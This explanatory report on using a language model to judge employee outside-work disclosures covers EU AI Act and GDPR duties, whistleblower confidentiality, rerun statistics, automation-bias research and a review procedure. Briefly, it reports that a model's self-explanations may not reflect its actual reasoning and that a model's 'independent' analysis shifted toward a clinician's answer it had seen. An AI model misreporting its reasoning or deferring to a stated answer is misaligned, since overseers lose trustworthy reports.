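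Six months is too short in this case. The office refused the job in March, so it could have deleted the logs in September, a month before the appeal. Both retention articles require a period appropriate to the system's purpose and at least six months long, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The office should keep each record at least until the deadlines for appeals and legal claims have passed.

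The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an employer to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at work. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to help make decisions about people must tell those people that it is doing so. The article also covers human oversight.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A private company's system that is already in service on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their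 design changes. The amended article doesn't define a significant change, so a company that swapped its model in 2028 would need its change log to argue that the swap was or wasn't significant.

Technical standards could fill in the details, but delays to them were one reason for the postponement. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and auditors can certify organisations against it. One control requires the organisation to decide when its AI systems should record events, at a minimum while they are in use. The standard doesn't prescribe a record like the one above, and certification doesn't create a legal presumption that a system complies with the AI Act. ISO/IEC 24970, a more specific standard on logging, was still in draft in 2025.

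### Explaining an automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whatever the AI Act's timetable. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a second income could well count as a significant effect. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, present their side and contest the decision.

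A refusal can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if an officer signed it. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it. By analogy, the model's "refuse" output might count as the decision if officers nearly always accept it. The record of the reviewer's times, changes and reasons is then the best evidence, for both the company and the employee, of whether a person made the decision.

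When a decision falls under Article 22, Article 15 entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that this entitled her to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but showing how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

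A language model's own explanation is a poor guide to what was "actually applied", because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The Court's suggestion about different data works better because the office can rerun the case with and without the supplier relationship and tell the purchasing officer how often each version led to a refusal. The office should do this for every refusal while the model is still available, and store the results with the case.

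Article 86 of the AI Act adds a related right. People significantly affected by a decision based on most kinds of Annex III system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right depends on the high-risk classification, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

### Complete logs and confidential reports

The ethics office also receives reports of misconduct. Suppose a colleague reports that the purchasing officer approves the small firm's invoices, and someone adds the report to the disclosure file. A complete log now contains the report in the case file, in the text sent to the model and, if the model quoted it, in the raw output. The provider may keep another copy for as long as the contract allows.

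The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive forbids disclosing a reporter's identity to anyone beyond the authorised staff without the reporter's explicit consent, with narrow exceptions for investigations and court proceedings. The ban also covers any information from which someone could deduce the identity. Deleting the name may therefore not protect the reporter, because an allegation about invoices that only two people handle can identify who made it.

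Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping mainly metadata, hashes and redacted summaries in the shared log, and storing the full text separately with tighter access. Their design can log each export of evidence, so the office can check who accessed it. They also warn against using logs to monitor workers, which is a real risk when every entry records how fast a named officer works.

A plain hash does not protect information that someone can guess. If the log contains a plain hash of an employee's staff number and the company has 5,000 employees, anyone can hash all 5,000 numbers in a moment and look for the match. A short disclosure on a standard form may also be guessable. The office should use a keyed hash, which nobody can recalculate without a secret key.

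Separate storage also helps with deletion. Data protection law requires the office to erase personal data it no longer needs, but removing an entry from the middle of a hash chain breaks the chain. If the chain holds only keyed hashes, the office can delete the full text and the key and leave the chain intact. The auditor can then still see that a decision took place and who approved it, but can't reconstruct the reasons, so the office has to set the retention period carefully.

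The purchasing officer can use Article 15 to request a copy of the personal data in the log, including what the colleague's report alleges. The copy must not harm the rights of others, so the office would have to redact it first. The identity of the ethics officer who reviewed the case also has some protection. In the *Pankki S* case of 2023, the Court held that people can find out when and why a company's staff consulted their data, but not which employees did so, unless they need the names to exercise their rights. An employee who wants to show that a reviewer had a conflict of interest might meet that condition.

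Redaction after the event is risky, and the office can avoid most of it by not sending whistleblowers' reports to the model. An authorised officer can instead look up the invoices and add only what the company's own records show, namely that this employee approves payments to the firm. The prompt then includes the decisive fact, and the log can keep its exact text without mentioning a report. An auditor who wants to know why the officer checked the invoices has to ask someone authorised to see the report.

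## What review would justify relying on the outputs?

An ethics office can justify relying on a model's verdicts if it has tested the model on the office's own cases, against standards it set in advance, and if reviewers catch enough of the model's mistakes. The second condition is hard to meet because reviewers often follow a model's advice when it is wrong.

The table gives a procedure in order, with the reason for each step.

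| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the permitted uses | A test of one use says little about another |
| 2. Have people judge a set of past cases independently | Otherwise the office can measure only consistency |
| 3. Set acceptance thresholds | Anyone who sees the results first can choose thresholds that the model meets |
| 4. Measure repeatability, robustness and agreement with the reference set | A model can do well on one and badly on the others |
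| 5. Refer doubtful cases to an officer | Repeated runs don't settle close cases |
| 6. Have officers judge a random sample of accepted cases | The model may be wrong on every run |
| 7. Retest after any change of prompt or model | The results apply only to what the office tested |
| 8. Give employees an appeal | They may know facts that the file leaves out |

### Permitted uses and past cases

Ojewale and colleagues recommend that an organisation record, when it selects a model, the intended field of use, the excluded uses, any risks that need more testing, and who is responsible for the system. The ethics office could write that the model may judge disclosures of outside work but not gifts, complaints or reports of misconduct. Without a written limit, an officer who likes the model's results on outside work may start using it for harassment complaints, which nobody has tested it on.

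The reference set should contain last year's disclosures but not last year's decisions, which may repeat old mistakes. Two officers judge each file separately, without seeing the old decision, the model's verdict or each other's answer. If they agree, their verdict becomes the reference; otherwise the file goes into a contested group, where the best output is usually "refer". Whoever writes the prompt shouldn't see any of these files, because they could easily adjust the prompt until it fits the known cases.

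Agreement with the reference set doesn't prove that a verdict is right. If both officers misread "supplier", a model that applies the word correctly will be marked wrong, so someone has to read the disagreements as well as count them.

### Where should the thresholds come from?

No published figure establishes how much inconsistency the office should accept. Elkins and Chun offer cut-offs for their Syntactic Variation Index, which is the gap between a model's highest and lowest endorsement rates over four wordings of a proposal. They suggest an organisation might require a score below 0.3 before it releases a model. In an appendix, they recommend a score below 0.2 for autonomous systems and below 0.5 for systems with a human reviewer, but they also suggest there that a ban on autonomous decisions be considered only above 0.5.

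These limits are conventions. Elkins and Chun fixed the boundaries of 0.2 and 0.5 before their analysis, so they couldn't choose boundaries that suited the results. But they call them descriptive bins, and they didn't test whether models below a boundary make better decisions than models above it. A model that tossed a coin would average about 0.19 and meet all three limits. An average can also hide a weakness in one field. Grok 4.1 with reasoning was one of only five models out of 23 to average below 0.3, at 0.23, but it scored 0.62 on the financial dilemmas.

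The office would do better to start from the mistakes it wants to avoid. It might accept the model only if it approves at most 5 per cent of jobs that involve a real conflict of interest, refuses at most 2 per cent of harmless jobs, and changes its verdict on reruns no more often than the officers do when they judge the same files twice. The office should also decide in advance what happens if the model fails, for instance that it may only draft questions. These limits are conventions too, but the people responsible for the policy can defend them because each refers to something that happens to an employee or to the company.

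### What sixty clean reruns can establish

If a verdict flips with probability $p$ on each independent repeat, the chance of seeing no flips in $n$ repeats is $(1-p)^n$. The largest flip rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 60 repeats without a flip, this gives an upper limit of 4.9 per cent, so the true flip rate could still be that high. The limit is roughly $3/n$ for $n$ repeats without a flip, and the office needs 299 of them to bring it down to 1 per cent. The office should compare its threshold with the upper limit, not the observed rate, because two flips in 60 give an observed rate of about 3 per cent but an upper limit of about 10 per cent.

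The 60 repeats also have to cover different cases. Suppose that one disclosure in ten departs from its reference verdict on half of its runs, while the other nine never change. The average flip rate is then 5 per cent. If the auditor picks one disclosure and runs it 60 times, there is a 90 per cent chance of picking a steady one and seeing no flips. With six disclosures and ten runs each, the chance of seeing no flips is 53 per cent. With 60 disclosures and one run each, it is 5 per cent. All three tests use 60 runs. Real cases also vary in how often their verdicts change. In the Reddit study, some kinds of verdict flipped six times as often as others.

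Robustness tests also need varied edits. In that study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that the verdicts on 37.9 per cent of the dilemmas held under surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed, so an office that only swapped synonyms would have missed all of these flips.

### Voting and referral

Running each disclosure through the model several times and taking the majority verdict removes most of the random variation in clear cases, but much less in close ones. The table assumes two possible verdicts and independent runs. All figures are percentages.

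| Runs giving the commoner verdict | Three runs unanimous | Majority of five gives the commoner verdict | At least nine of ten runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 97 | over 99 | over 99 |
| 90 | 73 | 99 | 74 |
| 80 | 52 | 94 | 38 |
| 70 | 37 | 84 | 15 |
| 60 | 28 | 68 | 5 |

When a verdict appears on 60 per cent of runs, a majority vote over five runs gives the other verdict almost a third of the time. The employee receives only one answer and cannot see this. At 70 per cent, the figure used earlier for the purchasing officer's refusal, 16 per cent of five-run votes would give the milder verdict.

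The office should therefore use repeated runs to find close cases and send those to an officer. Three runs are too few. A rule that refers every case without a unanimous result will refer 27 per cent of the cases that get the same verdict on 90 per cent of runs, and it will let through 28 per cent of those that get the same verdict on only 60 per cent. Ten runs separate the two groups better if the office refers every case in which fewer than nine runs agree. Suppose that of 300 disclosures in a year, 240 would get the same verdict on 99 per cent of runs, 40 on 90 per cent and 20 on 60 per cent. Both rules refer about 31 or 32 files, but the three-run rule lets through five or six of the 20 close cases and the ten-run rule only one. Ten runs per case would total 3,000 a year, which is still cheap.

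Repeated runs won't find every fragile case. Cases whose verdicts vary between reruns are more likely to flip when reworded, but some steady ones flip too. Elkins and Chun recommend asking the model about each decision in both a positive and a negative form and flagging any case where the answers conflict. The office could ask for its usual verdict under two approved wordings of the question and refer any case where the verdicts differ. It should also refer files that are missing a fact or involve a kind of job the reference set doesn't cover.

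### Do reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

Referral and sampling both depend on an officer noticing when the model is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contrary information, makes this doubtful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

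Wrong suggestions mislead experienced reviewers too, though less often. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest. Officers will have the same reason to trust a model that has handled months of routine disclosures well.

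In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who also received explanations followed correct advice 74.6 per cent of the time and overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time. At those rates, review could add more errors than it removes. If the model got 30 of 300 disclosures wrong, the reviewer would correct 11 of those errors but overturn 69 correct verdicts. The experiment wasn't about ethics, and trained officers may do much better, but the office can't assume so without testing them.

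Professionals don't necessarily notice unfairness. EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which personnel and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow advice from an AI system that wasn't programmed for fairness as from one that was.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5 per cent of the time with a model's help and 37.2 per cent without it. They rarely replaced a correct answer with a wrong one because of the model. The model alone scored 77.1 per cent, so the clinicians gained by deferring to it. An ethics office has no comparable evidence that its model's judgements are better than its officers'.

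### Moral advice, with and without reasons

People defer to advice on moral questions too. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, showed people advice on the footbridge dilemma and then asked whether it was right to push the stranger. The advice favored or opposed pushing, came with or without an argument, and was attributed to either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral adviser. The table divides the 1,269 participants by the advice they saw and gives the percentage of each group who thought pushing was right.

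| Adviser | Argument | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | yes | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | no | 77 | 23 |
| Moral adviser | yes | 75 | 18 |
| Moral adviser | no | 78 | 19 |

The direction of the advice had a large effect, but the argument had no statistically significant effect. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that relieves them of a hard choice. They ran the experiment in May 2023, when chatbots were new to most people, so the size of the effect may have changed.

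Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found instead that reasons increased conformity. Their 165 participants answered moral dilemmas alone, after a group of actors had answered, or after a supposed AI system had given either bare answers or answers with a sentence or two of philosophy. The AI answers with reasons influenced participants almost as much as the actors did. However, the measure is confusing because Venerina and colleagues treat closeness to a set of "predicted" answers as conformity, but also say that these answers came from the control group, who faced no pressure.

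Advice doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another person, but neither conversation changed their final decisions. People may hold firmer views about their own money than about strangers on a bridge. An officer judging somebody else's weekend job has no money at stake, so the study is only limited evidence that a model's advice wouldn't sway the office's decisions.

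### When do explanations help a reviewer?

Outside moral questions, the evidence on explanations is mixed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations made people follow correct advice more often (up from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent) but did not significantly change how often they overrode wrong advice. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted strangers' incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. A language model's written analysis did not significantly affect their accuracy or their reliance on the AI system's advice.

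Explanations worked much better on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw only the model's answer got 48.5 per cent right, while those who also saw its explanation got 72.5 per cent. The model alone got 60 per cent, so the explanations helped people correct some of its errors, though fewer than half.

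A likely reason for the difference is that some explanations are easier to check than others. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking an answer was easier than working it out alone. A reader can follow an LSAT argument step by step, but no explanation lets a reviewer verify whether a stranger will reoffend.

An officer reviewing a conflict-of-interest verdict can check that the small firm is on the supplier register and that the policy forbids paid work for suppliers, but can't check in the same way whether the job is minor enough to excuse. The office should therefore have the model quote the policy clause and the sentence in the disclosure that it relies on. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports earlier findings that sources people can verify reduce over-reliance, whereas explanations in general make people rely more on answers,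 whether right or wrong.

### Judging before or after seeing the verdict

Officers should probably write down their own verdict before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that doing so reduces over-reliance. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries influenced people's opinions of products more when they came before other users' reviews than after.

The best trial of the two orders gave a less clear result. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when they saw the model's opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave their own first, compared with 75 per cent with ordinary resources. The gap between 85 and 82 could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. Those who saw the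 model's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. This is to be expected with an accurate model, since clinicians who lean towards its answers will usually be right.

Everett and colleagues also found that receiving the clinician's answer first biased the model towards it. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3 per cent of the time when it went first, and 48 per cent of the time when it had already received the clinician's answer. The ethics office should therefore keep the officer's verdict out of the prompt, because otherwise the model's agreement will be little evidence that the verdict is right.

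People who make their own judgement first can still be swayed by a model's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had made their own estimates moved them about halfway towards the AI system's on average, and further under time pressure. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found that people reversed moral judgements they had already given after reading a model's counterarguments, though the study didn't compare these with counterarguments from a person.

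When officers judge a case before seeing the model's verdict, the office can see whether they then change their own. If an officer writes "allow", reads the model's "refuse" and changes to "refuse", the record contains both verdicts, and the office can require the officer to name the fact or clause that prompted the change. If officers switch to the model's verdict in almost every disagreement and rarely name a fact or clause, their review adds little. Officers may dislike the extra step. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that measures that make people deliberate can reduce over-reliance but get worse ratings from users.

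The office can also test its reviewers by attaching deliberately wrong verdicts to 20 old files and counting how many each officer corrects. An officer who corrects only eight is a weak safeguard. Walter (2023) argued in a policy brief that organisations should use human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The article will apply to the ethics office's tool if the tool falls within the Act's employment category.

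Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of this provision. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain biometric identification systems.

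Awareness of a bias doesn't remove it, and Article 14 sets no error rate for reviewers to meet. Elkins and Chun describe their checklist as compatible with the Act's requirements, but the Act contains none of their numbers, and they say they didn't attempt to formally validate compliance. A company could train its officers about automation bias and give them a button marked "override", and still nobody might use it. The test with wrong verdicts would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate.

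### Sampling, retesting and appeals

Suppose the model's verdict stands in 270 of the year's 300 disclosures. If an officer judges a random 60 of those 270 without seeing the verdicts, and a comparison then shows no mistakes, up to 11 of the 270 verdicts could still be wrong, at 95 per cent confidence. The sample should include extra "allow" verdicts because employees rarely appeal against them.

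The office should rerun the whole reference set after any change to the prompt, the model, the settings or the software that extracts the verdict. It should compare the results case by case, because the agreement rate can stay the same when new mistakes replace corrected ones. After a change of policy, officers also have to judge the affected reference cases again. The office also needs to run a smaller, fixed set of cases every month, because providers can change a service without announcing it.

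An appeal should go to someone who took no part in the first decision and who reads the employee's statement before the model's output. Rerunning the model is no substitute, because with a 0.30 chance of the milder verdict, it would overturn three in ten refusals like the purchasing officer's by chance. A human reviewer can also ask questions, and might learn that the purchasing officer has no say over which packaging the company buys. When an appeal succeeds, the office should look for other employees with the same facts and add the case to the reference set.

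### Drafting questions, sorting cases and deciding them

The amount of review needed depends mostly on what happens to a case if the model is wrong and nobody notices.

| | Drafting questions for a committee | Sorting cases | Deciding cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst mistake | An invented fact, or a question that steers the committee | A conflict of interest in the routine pile | A wrong refusal or approval that takes effect |
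| Repeatability | Hardly matters | Matters for cases marked routine | Matters for every verdict |
| Main test | Whether members find the questions accurate and useful | Share of known conflicts marked routine | All the thresholds, for each verdict separately |
| People's part | They decide everything | They decide everything, but read routine files less closely | Referrals, samples and appeals |

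When the model drafts questions, variation between runs can help, because a second run may produce questions the first one missed. The committee should list its own questions first, so that the model's list doesn't limit what members think about. The prompt should also tell the model not to make a recommendation, because bare advice strongly influenced people in Krügel and colleagues' experiment.

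Even sorting is hard to test. To show that the model marks fewer than 5 per cent of real conflicts as routine, the office needs about 60 real conflicts in its reference set, and the model must miss none of them. If one disclosure in ten is a conflict, the office needs 600 disclosures, which take two years to accumulate. A random 100 would contain about ten conflicts, and a perfect score on ten is compatible with a miss rate of 26 per cent. The office can add conflicts by altering copies of old files, though invented conflicts may be easier to spot than real ones. It also has to make sure that somebody reads the files marked routine. If the software closes them automatically, the model's "routine" label becomes a decision to allow what was disclosed.

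Letting the model decide cases requires every step in the procedure. The office could reduce the risk by letting only steady "allow" verdicts take effect and sending every proposed refusal or condition to an officer. No employee would then lose a job because of the model's verdict alone. But wrong approvals would still harm the company, and officers would receive many files that the model had already marked as problems. Those are the files where it matters most that officers form their own judgment before looking at the model's verdict.
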